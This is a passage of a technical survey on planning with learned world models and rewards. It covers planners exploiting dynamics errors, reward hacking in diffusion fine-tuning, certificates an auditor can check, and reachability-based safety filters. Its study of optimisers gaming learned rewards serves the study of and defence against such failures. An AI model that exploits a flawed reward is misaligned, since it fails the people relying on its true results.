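The most careful measurements are of dynamics error. Tian and colleagues tested publicly released world models that predict the features an image encoder would extract from the next frame. The planner receives a picture of the goal and looks for actions whose predicted final features are close to the goal's. The predicted cost is the distance between these two sets of features. The true cost is the same distance computed with the real final frame after the plan is carried out, so any gap between the two costs comes from errors in the dynamics model.

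In the Wall task, an agent has to get through a door between two rooms. Tian and colleagues used DINO-WM as the world model and CEM as the planner, which drew 300 sequences of 25 actions in each of 30 iterations and kept the best 30 each time. They executed the current plan after every iteration on 148 problems. The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 iterations and fell to 39% after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. With 60 iterations, the success rate fell to 28%.

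At least one of the 30 plans worked on 122 of the 148 problems, but the final plan failed on 64 of those 122 (52%). This measure is a little harsh, because it counts a plan that worked once by luck as a solution the planner later lost. But luck doesn't explain why the failing plan had a lower predicted cost than the working one in all 61 problems where Tian and colleagues could compare the two.

The cause is the same selection effect that makes a maximum over noisy value estimates too high. Early in the search, candidate plans differ a lot in quality, so the ones that look better mostly are better. After 10 iterations, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates also appeared in their true costs. After 20 iterations only 44% did, because the model predicted about the same cost for all the remaining candidates, and CEM was choosing largely by the model's errors.

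The damage varied greatly between tasks. Across thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. The worst result was for MPPI with DINO-WM on Wall, which lost 75 of 111. With the same world model, CEM lost none of the 50 problems it had solved on PointMaze, a navigation task, and none of the 46 on PushT, where the agent pushes a block into position.

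On Wall, Tian and colleagues traced the failures to a mistake in the training data. In the video frames the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the recorded positions showed only one. The world model learned both rates and had a normal test error, yet it predicted only half the change in position that an action caused. The planner exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. Retraining the model on corrected positions raised success to 82% and cut the share of lost problems to 5%. Further training on the uncorrected labels hardly helped.

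Failed plans were hard to recognise from the model's predictions. An AUROC of 1 means that a score separates good plans from bad ones perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. On Wall, the AUROC was 0.51 for the predicted cost and 0.47 for the distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example. The model predicted an ordinary final state for a plan that would actually leave the agent on the wrong side of the wall. Limiting actions to the range in the training data removed some bad plans on Wall but lowered the success rate on two other tasks.

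Checking the actions worked better. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer, from two consecutive states, the sum of the five actions between them. They applied it to the states predicted for each candidate plan and penalised those whose actions did not match the inferred sums. With this *round-trip check*, success rose from 39% to 76% on Wall after 30 iterations, and from 64% to 79% on a task of moving a cube with a robot arm. Planners that had been losing few problems gained nothing significant, and some did worse in the tests, so the check isn't a good default.

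The check cannot detect errors in the learned reward. If the reward puts the target in the wrong place, the planned actions and predicted states still agree with each other, so the penalty is zero for the plan that goes there.

### Early stopping

If the true return rises and then falls, the simplest remedy is to stop at the peak. Stopping CEM after 11 iterations on Wall would raise success from 39% to 56%. Tian and colleagues also got 56% when they chose the stopping point on separate practice problems, so the method doesn't depend on knowing the test results. The best stopping point varies between problems, and choosing it perfectly for each one would have solved 82%, but nothing in the model's predictions indicated when to stop. Early stopping made no difference on TwoRoom, another navigation task.

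Choosing when to stop training requires a measure other than the score being maximised. In *ReDiF*, Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee (2025) use policy gradient to train a fast image generator to produce the same final images as a slower one. Their reward compares features extracted by fixed encoders, so it doesn't detect image changes that don't affect those features. Once other changes stop improving the reward, the generator drifts in these undetected directions. The reward keeps rising after image quality has levelled off, so they choose the length of training using FID, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of a reference set.

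Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Less, Achieve More*, apply a related idea to the denoising steps within a single image. They skip training on the earliest steps, where the image is still mostly noise, and on the last steps, where the learned score of the predicted image has levelled off. They argue that training on those last steps mainly encourages reward hacking. However, the method uses the learned score to choose where training ends, so it can't detect that the learned reward is wrong while it is still rising. In the running example, the learned return levels off only near 1.6, long after the true return has peaked.

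Early stopping also works only if the true return rises before it falls. In the earlier ridge example, it fell from the first step, so the best choice was not to search at all.

### Gradient planning compared with sampling

The ripple example suggests that gradient planners will exploit errors in a world model more than sampling planners do. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* tests this with DINO-WM on 50 unseen PointMaze trajectories. Gradient planning steadily reduced the predicted distance to the goal, but the distance in the simulator did not fall with it. With CEM, a sampling planner, the predicted and simulator distances were practically the same.

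Tian and colleagues' CEM planner also lost no problems with DINO-WM on PointMaze, but their results on Wall show that this doesn't hold everywhere. Sampling planners avoid errors in the slopes, but they still choose the plan with the best score, and a long enough search finds plans whose scores are wrong.

The gradient-planning paper tries two ways of retraining the world model. The first runs the planner, simulates what its actions would really do, and adds the results to the training data. The second is *adversarial training*, which perturbs the states and actions in the training data in the direction that most increases the prediction error, then trains the model on the result. The success rates below are percentages, measured with the planner replanning as it goes.

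| Task | Gradient planning | With simulated data added | With adversarial training | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |

More data from the states the planner visits helped on only one of the three tasks and did not close the gap between prediction and simulation. Adversarial training narrowed the gap and let gradient planning match or outperform CEM in about a tenth of the computing time. This fits the earlier point that gradient planners need accurate slopes.

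Adversarial training may not make the slopes accurate. It perturbs an action but keeps the original next state as the target, so it teaches the model that small changes in the action make no difference. This removes ripples but also slightly flattens real effects. In the paper's experiments, overly large perturbations made planning worse.

*Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* changes the planner but not the world model. Its planner, GRASP, treats intermediate states as free variables, adds noise to them, and penalises any mismatch with the model's predictions. The paper shows why gradients with respect to the state are dangerous. Even from a start far from the goal, a tiny change to the input state made the model predict that the agent would reach the goal in one step without acting. Blocking these gradients raised the success rate on a 40-step version of PushT from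 46.6% to 59.0%.

GRASP still needs costates. At regular intervals it runs a few steps of ordinary gradient descent through the whole trajectory, and without these steps success fell to 1.6%. The paper also proves that if an objective's only minimisers are trajectories that are possible under the model, the objective must depend on the gradients with respect to the state. Blocking these gradients therefore gives up an exact solution of the planning problem, at least for part of the search.

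Gradients become more useful as plans get longer. On PushT, CEM solved 61.4% of the problems at 40 steps and plain gradient descent solved 51.0%. At 50 steps gradient descent did better, solving 37.6% to CEM's 30.2%. At 80 steps CEM solved 2.8%, gradient descent 6.4% and GRASP 10.4%. But the paper defines success as reaching the goal "under the learned world model", so these figures show which planner searches better, and a plan that exploited an error in the model would count as a success.

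The number of action variables also matters. *Closing the Train-Test Gap* tests planners on human body movements with 48 action variables. At the longest horizon on this task, CEM did worse than gradient planning, even without adversarial training.

### Costates in place of a critic

The experiments with HAC come closest to directly comparing the maximum principle with the Bellman equation. Gu and colleagues compared HAC with a version of DDPG that uses the same learned dynamics but trains a critic on simulated multi-step trajectories. HAC did clearly better at swinging up a pendulum and was better or competitive on three longer tasks. When they started a simple linear system from a state unlike those in training, the policy trained with a critic became erratic, while HAC's stayed stable.

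Another experiment compared HAC with three other methods for learning from fixed datasets of random behaviour. HAC had the highest average return on four of five tasks. On the fifth, a hopping robot, its average return was 168, against 210 for the best alternative, whose results varied by about 200 either way. Episodes on that task end early if the robot reaches an unhealthy state, and errors in the learned dynamics can take simulated trajectories into such states.

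HAC plans only three to ten steps ahead in these experiments. If there is no terminal reward, it sets the costate at the last step to zero, which assumes that the state reached there has no further value. Critics are used to estimate that value. Model errors accumulate less over short trajectories, so part of HAC's advantage may come from ignoring the distant future on tasks where it matters little.

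The theory behind HAC is also weaker than it looks. Gu and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a local optimum if the gradient of the return changes at a limited rate. They consider this condition mild, but their dynamics model is a ReLU network, so the gradient can jump. They also prove that, for quadratic rewards, the largest error in H is no greater than the largest error in the critic. But H and the critic's value are different quantities, and a smaller error in one doesn't by itself imply a better policy.

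All of these comparisons give the algorithm the true reward. They show how errors in learned dynamics affect the two approaches, but they don't test what happens when the reward is wrong.

### Image generators trained on a learned reward

Image generation is the reverse case. The denoising steps are known exactly because they are the generator's own, and the reward is a network trained on human ratings. Experimenters can apply both costates and policy gradients to the same learned reward.

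Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on several rewards, including an aesthetic score and a model of human preferences. They looked for two signs of reward hacking. They used other preference models to check whether images still matched the text prompt, and the average difference between pairs of images to check whether they had started to look alike. DRaFT and ReFL, which backpropagate the reward, reached high aesthetic scores, but their match with the prompts and their diversity fell sharply. DDPO, the policy-gradient method, never reached comparable aesthetic scores.

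These results suggest that costates lead to more reward hacking, but they don't prove it. DDPO optimised the learned reward less, so it had less opportunity to hack it. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), a survey, also reports that DRaFT reached higher rewards faster than policy-gradient methods. A fair test would compare the methods at the same learned score. The other preference models are proxies too, and may share some of the first one's errors.

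In theory, backpropagation and policy gradients may not differ deeply. Tighkhorshid and colleagues point out that the two have the same average gradient over the same random denoising process. In *Reward Score Matching*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) show that many training methods of both kinds estimate the gradient of one value function, but differ in how noisy their estimates are and in the shortcuts they take. With enough samples and no shortcuts, both kinds would optimize the same learned reward.

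The noise in an estimate of the reward's slope depends on how jagged the reward is. In the running example with the ripple, we can estimate the slope of the terminal reward at an end point of 0 by adding random displacements with a standard deviation of 0.1. One method averages the slopes at the displaced points. The other multiplies each change in value by the displacement, divides by 0.1², and averages the results. Both estimates average 2, the true slope without the ripple. But a single slope is typically off by 71, and a single estimate from values by about 3. Getting the average to within about 0.1 takes roughly 500,000 slopes or 800 comparisons of values. Without the ripple, a single slope would be off by only 0.2, so using slopes would be far more efficient than comparing values.

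Carrying a costate through every denoising step takes a lot of memory and can be unstable, so DRaFT often carries it through only the last few. ReFL uses the reward's slope at a predicted finished image, and that prediction can be badly wrong while the image is still mostly noise. Lee and colleagues instead used the slope at the actual finished image for every step. In the terms of the maximum principle, they kept the end condition and skipped the costate equation. The learned reward rose faster, with a competitive trade-off between reward and distance from the original generator. Lee and colleagues say their changes do not eliminate reward hacking.

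Training an image generator with policy gradients can also lead to reward hacking. In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) compare methods at the same aesthetic score, so unequal optimisation doesn't skew the comparison. They use a dozen measures covering preference, fidelity, diversity and richness of detail. Their own method gives different denoising steps different rewards, and they report that it does better on fidelity, diversity and detail. They blame reward hacking on the usual practice of giving every step the final reward. This explanation is doubtful, because when the only reward comes at the end, the final score is exactly the return from each step onwards. Giving every step that score can make training noisy, but on average the generator still learns to maximise the same learned reward.

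### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have compared the true returns of the maximum principle and dynamic programming when both use the same learned reward and known dynamics. The HAC experiments compare costates with a critic but use the true reward. The image experiments use a learned reward, but they compare costates with policy gradients and have no true reward to measure against.

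A small system would be enough for the experiment. With two or three state variables, a grid can hold the whole value function, and shooting or gradient ascent can start from many plans. The experimenter would choose a true reward, fit a network to comparisons generated from it, and record the true and learned returns throughout the search. Plotting the true return against the learned return, instead of against computing time, would separate the effect of the method from the effect of searching harder. Repeating the experiment with networks of different smoothness would show whether slope errors as large as the ripple's occur in trained rewards.

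## What an outsider can check

Suppose a company shows an auditor a plan or policy and claims it is the best one for the learned reward. Repeating the search may take too long, so the auditor asks for a *certificate*, an object that lets someone check the claim with less work. The maximum principle supplies a costate, and dynamic programming supplies a value function. A costate takes much less work to check than a value function, but it also proves much less.

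### Checking a single path

An auditor can check an extremal by simulating the plan, then confirming that the costate satisfies its equation and end condition and that each action maximises the Hamiltonian.

Checking a plan with 1,000 short time steps and ten possible actions at each step takes one backward pass for the costate and 10,000 evaluations of H. This is practical even for the ten-jointed arm, whose grid had 10⁴⁰ points, because the auditor checks only the states on the path.

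All roughly 255,000 extremals for the rippled reward would pass the same check, including those with a true return of about −2,000. The auditor also needs the conjugate-time or concavity tests to rule out more than first-order improvements.

### Bounding the residual over all states

Let V̂ be a proposed value function for a discounted problem. Its *residual* at a state is the gap between V̂ and BV̂, where B is the Bellman operator, and δ is the largest residual over all states. B shrinks the largest gap between two functions by the factor γ, and the true V satisfies V = BV, so

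max|V̂ − V| ≤ max|V̂ − BV̂| + max|BV̂ − BV| ≤ δ + γ·max|V̂ − V|.

The value error is therefore at most

δ/(1 − γ).

The policy that takes the best-looking action under V̂ has a return within

2γδ/(1 − γ)

of the best possible, because both the value function and the policy's return lie within γδ/(1 − γ) of BV̂. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.001, the value error is at most 0.1 and the policy loses at most 0.198. *Value-Refined Modal Fixed-Point Semantics with Certified Choice and Public Share-Alike Certificates* (2026) derives the same expression as a limit on the loss from one choice. Adding up that limit over all future steps would give 19.8, so the direct argument is a hundred times tighter.

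Checking V̂ takes one pass through every state and action, whereas computing it by value iteration can take hundreds. The result applies only to the learned reward. If that reward is off by up to 0.01, the limit on regret rises from 0.198 to 2.198.

With a finite horizon in continuous time, the residual is the amount by which V̂ violates the HJB equation. If V̂ is smooth, its residual is at most d everywhere, and it is within e₁ of the terminal reward at time T, then its value error at time t is at most e₁ + d(T − t). *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) proves this bound for safety problems. The policy derived from V̂ loses at most twice the bound. For a horizon of 2 with d = 0.01 and e₁ = 0, the value error is at most 0.02 and the policy's loss is at most 0.04.

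An infinite horizon without discounting needs a different condition, because even a tiny constant residual would add up without limit. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions of Lyapunov and Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equations* (2026) requires the residual at each state to be at most a fraction ε of the running cost of being in that state, which falls to zero at the target. If this bound holds for both positive and negative residuals and the system settles at the target, integrating along trajectories shows that the policy's total cost is at most (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) times the minimum, or about 2% more for ε = 0.01.

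In continuous time, the policy depends on the gradient of the value function, so accurate values alone would not be enough. Adding the ripple 0.01·sin(10,000x) to the value function of the running example changes each value by at most 0.01 but the policy's speed by up to 100. The problem shows up in the residual, which rises to about 5,000. *Bounding the Error of Value Functions in Sobolev Norm* (2025) measures errors in the derivatives as well as the values, and connects them to both the residual and the policy's loss.

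### Why sampling states is not enough

In this example, 10,000 offices each have a door to the same storeroom. A robot earns 0.5 per step for staying in an office. Once it enters the storeroom, it earns nothing and can't leave. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an office has a value of 50 and the storeroom has a value of 0.

Now let V̂ be 100 for the storeroom and 99 for every office. In an office, staying appears to be worth 0.5 + 0.99 × 99 = 98.51 and leaving 0.99 × 100 = 99. The larger of these equals V̂, so the residual is zero. Only the storeroom has a nonzero residual, which is 1. A random sample of 1,000 rooms misses the storeroom 90% of the time, and the average residual is 0.0001. Yet the resulting policy sends the robot from every office into the storeroom, where it loses the entire return.

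Checking more samples can reduce the share of states that might be bad, but it doesn't limit how bad those states could be. In *ConDR*, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) sampled 200,000 combinations of state and time for a learned safety function, sorted the violations from smallest to largest, and used the 198,137th as their bound. With 99.9% confidence, the violation is below that bound on 99% of the sampling distribution. The remaining 1% could contain a violation of any size, so Givens and colleagues don't call the result a formal certificate.

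An auditor can prove a bound from samples if they also know how fast the residual can change between them. *Monotone Neural Policy Iteration for High-Dimensional First-Order Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman Equations* (2026) proves a bound this way for a test problem with one position variable. The proof handles position by algebra and divides time into 20,000 cells. It uses interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges of numbers and rounds them outwards, to show that the value error is at most 0.000009. The candidate had only 25 parameters and the same form as the known solution, which made the task much easier. A grid with 20,000 cells along each of six axes would have about 6 × 10²⁵ cells.

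### One-sided certificates

An auditor who only wants to know how much better another plan could be doesn't need the exact value function. Take a smooth function W with

∂W/∂t + H⁰(x, ∇W) ≤ 0 everywhere, and W(x, T) ≥ g(x).

Half of the argument for the verification theorem shows that no plan starting from x at time t can return more than W(x, t). Running any plan from there gives a lower limit on the best return, so that plan falls short of the best by at most W(x, t) minus its own return.

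In the running example, the constant function W = 1 qualifies. Both its derivatives are zero, the best action for a zero slope is to stand still, and the terminal reward never exceeds 1. A plan that earns 0.8 is therefore within 0.2 of the best. The exact value function lowers the limit to 0.8, but so does a simpler function:

W(x, t) = 0.8 + 0.4x − 0.08t.

The straight-line function has slope 0.4, which is the costate, and falls over time at the rate H = 0.08. At time 2 it exceeds the terminal reward by (x − 0.8)², which is never negative. The function proves that the plan from 0 is globally optimal without requiring computed values for other states. The same construction works for any extremal that meets Arrow's concavity condition.

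With the terminal reward |x(2)|, no straight line gives a tight limit, because it would need different slopes to the right and left of 0 to stay above |x|. The function |x| + 1 − t/2 works despite its kink. A Lipschitz function gives a valid upper limit if it satisfies the inequality wherever it has derivatives, because averaging the function over tiny displacements removes the kinks and, for each fixed action, preserves the inequality up to a small error. The false solution W from the earlier comparison of the methods, with W(0, 0) = 9, is therefore a valid upper limit, though a poor one.

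If W violates the inequality by at most d, adding d(T − t) to W restores the inequality. *Certified Approximation of Probabilistic Reachable Sets via Parabolic Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs Equations* (2026) uses bounds of this form to bracket the value from above and below for systems with random noise. It also warns that a neural network that solves a simpler equation for fixed policies can violate the full equation in either direction, so the final function still needs checking.

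These limits apply to whichever reward g and r describe. With the learned target at 2, the function 0.2 + 0.8x − 0.32t proves that no plan has a learned return above 0.2, but the plan that ends at 0.8 has a true return of 0.8. To turn a limit on the learned return into one on the true return, the auditor must add the largest amount by which the learned reward could underestimate the true one.

The constant 1 is a more robust upper bound on the return, because it holds for every terminal reward that never exceeds 1, wherever the target is, as long as movement can only reduce the return. But it doesn't limit how bad the outcome can be, so a plan with a true return of −2,000 is consistent with it.

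An auditor can rule out bad outcomes by treating harm as the reward. Suppose positions beyond 1.5 are forbidden and the point's speed can't exceed 0.7. The function W = x + 0.7(2 − t) satisfies the inequality for final position and equals 1.4 at the start, so no planner can push the point past 1.5, however wrong its reward is. But this certificate requires every possible behaviour to be safe, which is rarely true of a capable system.

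### Auditing a plan, a policy and a replanner

A plan with 100 steps visits 101 states, and people can inspect each of them before the agent moves. If they can judge the true reward in those states, they don't need the learned reward to evaluate the plan. In the running example, an auditor who knows that the target is at 1 would object to a plan that ends at 1.6, and even more to one that ends at 40.8. But inspecting a plan doesn't reveal better plans that the learned reward underrates.

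The inspection also depends on the agent visiting those states. If a disturbance can add up to 0.1 to the point's velocity, the plan for 0.8 can end anywhere between 0.6 and 1. For the unstable dynamics x' = x + u and a horizon of 10, the same disturbance can move the end point by about 2,200, so the auditor learns almost nothing from inspecting the predicted path. Errors in the model can have the same effect. Some of the failing plans in Tian and colleagues' experiments had ordinary predicted end states.

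The states a policy visits depend on the disturbances that occur. If each of 20 steps can bring one of three disturbances, there are about 3.5 billion possible trajectories. An auditor can't read them all, but a residual bound covers them all because it applies to states instead of trajectories. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) addresses the case where the controller doesn't know exactly which state it is in.

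A planner that replans after every step is a policy, even though each of its outputs is a plan. For example, under the learned reward with a narrow bump at −3, a planner that uses small gradient steps starts at 0 and plans to end at 0.8. An auditor approves this plan, which goes nowhere near the bump. If a strong gust then leaves the point at −3.05 at t = 1, the planner finds the bump and stops there. The true return for the second half is about −15, although about −4.5 was still possible.

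An auditor can deal with this by approving each new plan, if there is time. The auditor can also approve a region and let the agent replan freely inside it, provided a safe fallback always exists. In *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Muenprasitivej and Aksaray (2026) compute the states from which an agent can reach a given target in the time available while avoiding an unsafe set, even under worst-case disturbances. If the target is an emergency landing site, a drone that stays among those states can always abandon its plan and land.

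A chatbot's single answer is a plan that someone can read in full before sending it. The chatbot is a policy, and users' replies are the disturbances.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* computes the states from which a system can avoid a forbidden set. The designers describe the set by a margin ℓ(x), such as the signed distance to the nearest obstacle, which is negative inside the set. The value V(x, τ) is the smallest margin the system will have over the next τ units of time if it acts as well as possible. If V is zero or more, the system can stay out of the forbidden set for that time. If there is an adversary, such as a pursuing aircraft, V is calculated as if the adversary acts to make the smallest margin as low as possible.

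V solves an equation much like the HJB equation. It never exceeds the current margin, and wherever it is below the margin, the best action just keeps it from falling as time passes. A *conservative* function W also stays at or below ℓ and satisfies

max over w in U of ∇W·f(x, w) − ∂W/∂τ ≥ 0 wherever W ≥ 0.

*Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (Jang and Xiao, 2026) proves in two lines that W is safe. An agent that follows the maximising action keeps W from falling, so W stays at or above zero, and so does the margin, which is at least W. The paper also shows that the best of all such functions recovers V on the safe states, so being conservative doesn't force a designer to give up any particular safe state.

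For a car at distance y from a wall, with speed v and maximum braking b, consider

W = y − v²/(2c).

Under full braking, W changes at the rate v(b/c − 1), so W is conservative whenever c is at most b. At 20 metres per second with b = 8, the car needs 25 metres to stop. Setting c = 6.4 requires 31.25 metres, which wastes some room but remains valid if the brakes are up to 20% weaker. Setting c = 9.6 requires only 20.8 metres, which is too short for the car to stop.

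This calculation doesn't use the learned reward, so an engineer can put a *safety filter* around any planner. The filter leaves the planner's actions unchanged until one would leave the certified states, then substitutes an action known to be safe. This is far less restrictive than requiring every behaviour to be safe. In Jang and Xiao's quadrotor tests, the states from which no behaviour could reach an obstacle made up only 35%, 3% and 17% of the reference safe set, depending on the room.

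A network may have to supply the margin. If the network's error is at most e, requiring V ≥ e instead of V ≥ 0 restores the guarantee. The error doesn't add up over time as it does for a running reward, because V depends on the smallest margin, not a sum. But e must again be a uniform bound, not an average.

### Verifying neural safety functions

Grid methods for reachability face the curse of dimensionality, so researchers train neural networks to approximate V. The networks can make mistakes, and calling an unsafe state safe is much worse than the reverse. Jang and Xiao prove that for problems without an adversary, a Lipschitz function that has the right terminal values and satisfies the equation almost everywhere can overestimate V but never underestimate it. An overestimate is harmless in an upper limit on returns, but in a safety claim it can make an unsafe state look safe.

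Solanki and colleagues check their network at all states with a solver that works with formulas instead of samples. It searches for a state where the residual exceeds the limit. If it finds one, training resumes near that state, and if it proves that none exists, the limit holds everywhere. Their example is a point with position and velocity, and their network has one hidden layer of 16 neurons. The solver certified a value error of at most 0.3 in 23 minutes. At 0.27 it found a counterexample in 22 seconds, and after retraining it certified that limit in 46 minutes. Certifying 0.243 took another 92 minutes, and the attempt at 0.2187 failed. These errors are large for this problem, where the lowest value of the function that defines the initial set is −0.5.

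*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) verifies somewhat larger networks, with two layers of 32 neurons, for systems with two to six state variables. It proves that a fixed backup controller never takes the system out of the certified states. Average times for the final solver run ranged from about 3 to 70 seconds. For a pendulum, the certified states covered 97% of the states from which the backup controller is safe. The figure was 70% for a robot arm and 45% for a pole balanced on a cart.

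They also used a certificate as a filter for a model racing car. In five simulated runs with obstacles, the ordinary controller crashed every time without the filter and never with it. The filter intervened 58% of the time on average. The backup controller crashed in four runs when used alone. Since the proof covers that controller, those runs must have left the certified states or departed from the verified model, which assumes, for example, that the free corridor has constant width. The proof also assumes that a learned model of the dynamics is exact on the certified states, and the training pipeline also learns the safety function from data.

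For larger systems, researchers train the network to be conservative and then test it. Givens and colleagues build W ≤ ℓ into the network's structure and train it to satisfy the other inequality by a margin ε. If the error in the dynamics changes the Hamiltonian by no more than ε, a network that achieves the margin everywhere remains conservative. Their method violated the required inequalities at 1% to 3% of sampled states, compared with 25% to 52% for two earlier methods.

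A network that never labels an unsafe state as safe can still make a poor safety filter. In one experiment, a network trained only to avoid that error classified every state as unsafe. Its filter overrode the controller with useless actions, and the aircraft collided in 35% of runs, about twice as often as with no filter.

| Work | State variables | How it checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solanki and colleagues | 2 | solver, all states | value error at most 0.243 |
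| Clement and colleagues | 2 to 6 | solver, all states of a learned model | 45% to 97% of the safe states certified |
| Givens and colleagues | 3 to 13 | samples and simulated runs | with 13 variables, collisions in 5.2% of runs, against 8.5% with no filter |
| Jang and Xiao | 3 and 10 | comparison with a grid, simulated runs | with 10 variables, collisions in 0.004% to 0.16% of runs |

Some of the collisions with 13 variables may have been unavoidable, because nobody could verify that the starting states were safe. With three variables, Jang and Xiao's model had no collisions in the nine obstacle layouts that stayed within its limit of six nearby obstacles. It failed in more crowded layouts. Jang and Xiao explicitly make no claim of formal soundness.

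Such checks are still needed when a system is trained for safety. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) notes that minimising a discounted safety loss does not guarantee that the resulting Q-function is safe, and uses an optimisation solver to verify it after training. A Q-function assigns values to actions directly, so a safety filter based on it can run without a model of the dynamics.

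### Does optimal control give false rigour?

In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that alignment research needs formal control theory. Much of the field tests particular models under particular conditions, and the results are hard to generalise or combine. Control theory offers stability analysis, reachability analysis and methods for bounded uncertainty, which could provide guarantees over a wider range of conditions. Perrier divides an AI system into ten layers, from hardware to society, and proposes specifying what engineers can measure and control in each layer and how it affects the others.

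Recht (2026) concludes nearly the opposite in *At least it's an ethos?*: "Optimal control gives you a false sense of interpretability and rigor". Recht first argues that computational limits force planners to use approximate dynamic programming on long problems, so nobody can be sure they are solving the original problem. If the planner can't observe the state exactly, the problem becomes harder still, and some versions are undecidable.

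The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the tractable case with linear dynamics and a quadratic reward, does have a robustness guarantee. According to MIT's *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors*, the system stays stable if the true response to the controls is at least half as strong as modelled. For example, for x' = x + u, LQR always gives u = −kx with k above 2, and the system is stable as long as the effective k exceeds 1.

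This guarantee assumes that the controller can measure the whole state. Engineers often have to estimate the state from noisy measurements instead, and the optimal estimator is a Kalman filter. *Guaranteed margins for LQG* (Doyle, 1978) uses a system with two state variables to show that a controller combined with this filter has no guaranteed margin. A tiny error in the model can make the system unstable, even though the controller and the filter are each optimal for that model.

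Recht also objects to reducing a design to one cost, because minimising it produces something cheap and fragile unless the designers write everything else they care about into the cost, the constraints or the solution method. Recht thinks real robustness comes from engineering expertise and years of simulation and pilot programmes. *Small World Models* (2026), a later post from the same lecture series, adds that control engineering depends on a model rich enough to describe what might happen but small enough to compute with.

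Perrier anticipates the objection that formal methods are infeasible for AI systems, and replies that stochastic control can provide high-probability bounds where absolute ones are unattainable. Such bounds are useful against random noise but much weaker against a planner that searches for the exceptions, as the robot in the office building does. Perrier's worked example has a similar gap. Perrier treats a language model's safety score as a linear function of the model's weights plus noise, and designs a controller to keep the score near a target. Even if the linear formula were accurate, the controller would keep a toxicity score low whether or not the score measured toxicity.

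Recht is right that a proof of optimality is worth little when the model or the objective is wrong. This criticism applies less to one-sided certificates, which prove an inequality rather than optimality. Even a crude approximation to a value function is a sound basis for a safety claim if someone verifies the inequality at every state, and a residual bound measures how far an approximate solution is from solving the original problem. Pilot programmes can't replace this verification, because they also sample states. But the complete proofs above cover at most six state variables and depend on a model of the dynamics.

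While a chatbot writes an answer, its dynamics are simple because each step just adds a word fragment to the text. The forbidden set is harder to specify because nobody has a formula for the texts that would help someone build a bomb. The margin would therefore have to come from a trained classifier, which would have the same kinds of error as a learned reward.

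## Changing the objective to limit the damage

Designers who distrust a learned reward can change the planner's objective. Most alternatives keep the learned reward and subtract a penalty for behaviour on which it may be wrong. Designers need evidence of where the errors are, which usually comes from a reference policy or from disagreement among several models.

### The KL penalty

With the Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty for leaving a reference policy π_ref, described earlier, the planner chooses π to maximise

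E_π[R̂] − λ·KL(π‖π_ref), where KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[ln(π/π_ref)].

The solution, as before, multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(R̂/λ). Dividing by Z = E_ref[exp(R̂/λ)] makes the results sum to 1 and gives the *tilted distribution* π̂. Written in terms of π̂, the objective is

λ ln Z − λ·KL(π‖π̂).

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So π̂ is the best policy, and its value is λ ln Z.

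For a task with many steps and known dynamics F, a value function can do the same reweighting one step at a time:

V(x) = λ ln E_ref[exp((r(x, w) + V(F(x, w)))/λ)],

where the average is over the actions w that the reference policy might take. This is the Bellman equation with a log-average in place of the maximum, and it approaches the ordinary equation as λ shrinks.

The running example already contains a KL penalty. Add noise, so that in each short interval of length h the point moves by uh plus a random step with standard deviation √h, and let the reference policy be u = 0. The KL divergence between the two policies' paths is then the average of the integral of u²/2, by a result called Girsanov's theorem. This is exactly the movement penalty, with λ = 1. Under the reference policy, the end point has mean 0 and variance 2. Tilting that distribution by the terminal reward gives a mean of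 0.8 and a variance of 0.4, and the value function is

V(x, t) = 1 − (1 − x)²/(5 − 2t) − ½ ln(5 − 2t).

The last term doesn't depend on x, so the gradient is the same as without noise, and the best policy is still u = 2(1 − x)/(5 − 2t).

This gives limited protection against errors in the reward. Under the reference policy, the point ends beneath the bump at −3 about 0.6% of the time. Maximising the learned reward with its bump of 20 raises that share to about 4%, and a bump of 25 would raise it to 84%, because the tilt is exponential in the reward.

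### Reaching the tilted distribution with costates

An image generator has far too many states for a table of V, but it can learn its policy from costates. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, write the controlled generator as

dx = (b(x, t) + σ(t)u) dt + σ(t) dB,

where b is the original generator's motion, B is random noise, and u is the correction to learn. The return is the learned score of the finished image minus the integral of |u|²/2. With the signs changed for maximisation, the best correction is u = σ∇V. Each round of training has four steps:

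1. Run the current policy and store the trajectory.
2. Set the costate at the end to the gradient of the learned reward at the finished image.
3. Carry it backwards with p' = −p·∂b/∂x.
4. Adjust the policy by least squares so that u(x, t) moves closer to σp(t) at the states on the trajectory.

The full costate equation for a policy has extra terms, (σp − u)·∂u/∂x, because the action changes with the state. At the optimum, u is the average of σp, so these terms average to zero and the method leaves them out. A single costate is a noisy estimate of ∇V, and least squares recovers the average. In the running example, b = 0, so each trajectory's costate stays at its final value, 2(1 − x(2)). Trajectories from 0 under the best policy end at 0.8 on average, so the average costate is 0.4, which is the correct speed.

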